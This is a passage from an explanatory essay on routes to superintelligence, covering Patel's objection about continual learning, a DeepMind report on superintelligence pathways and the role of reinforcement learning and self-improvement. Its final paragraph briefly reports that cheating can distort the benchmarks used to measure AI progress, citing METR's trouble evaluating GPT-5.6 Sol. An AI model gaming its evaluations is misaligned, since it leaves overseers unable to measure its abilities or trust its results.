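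The rapid progress in mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games in 2026 fits their forecast better than it fits the views of most sceptics. But automating office work is a lower standard than general superhuman capability, and a job isn't an unseen task if developers have prepared for it with suitable data.

Patel himself raised another objection in an essay the following month. He argued that an employee becomes useful by learning on the job for months, while a language model usually starts each session with the same weights. He compared this to the saxophone, which nobody would learn to play if each student tried once, was sent away after a mistake, and left only written notes for the next student, however good the notes were.

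Written notes have since worked better than this comparison suggests. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory accounted for much of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, and its weights didn't change during the games. But the rules of a puzzle are much easier to write down than the skill of managing a difficult client. Patel's concern here is very close to Sutton's, though a pretrained model with better continual learning might satisfy Patel but probably not Sutton.

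### RL in Google DeepMind's report

Legg and Hutter, who devised the formal measure of intelligence, co-wrote the DeepMind report with Genewein and colleagues. The report examines how an AI system that matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks could become superintelligent. To meet its standard for superintelligence, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

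RL isn't one of the report's four pathways to superintelligence, but it contributes to them in more limited ways. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on experience from simulation and the real world may overcome a shortage of good human data that would otherwise slow the scaling of models. Silver and Sutton make a similar diagnosis, but Genewein and colleagues would use experience to extend the existing approach instead of replacing it.

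RL also provides an example of the pathway in which AI improves itself. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein's later essay, *What comes after AGI?*, cites AlphaZero as a system that improved itself through data. Genewein's essay lists continual learning, world models and decision-making as weaknesses of current AI, and leaves open whether overcoming them requires a new paradigm. Silver and Sutton believe RL is the answer to all of them. Genewein's position is more cautious and seems better supported, since the most capable systems so far have combined RL with pretraining.

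Self-improvement can stall if the system cannot reliably evaluate its progress, as Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență* reports from the same analysis. The rules of chess determined whether a new version of AlphaZero had won. An AI system that redesigns its own training has to rely on experiments and benchmarks, which cheating can badly distort, as METR found when it struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol.
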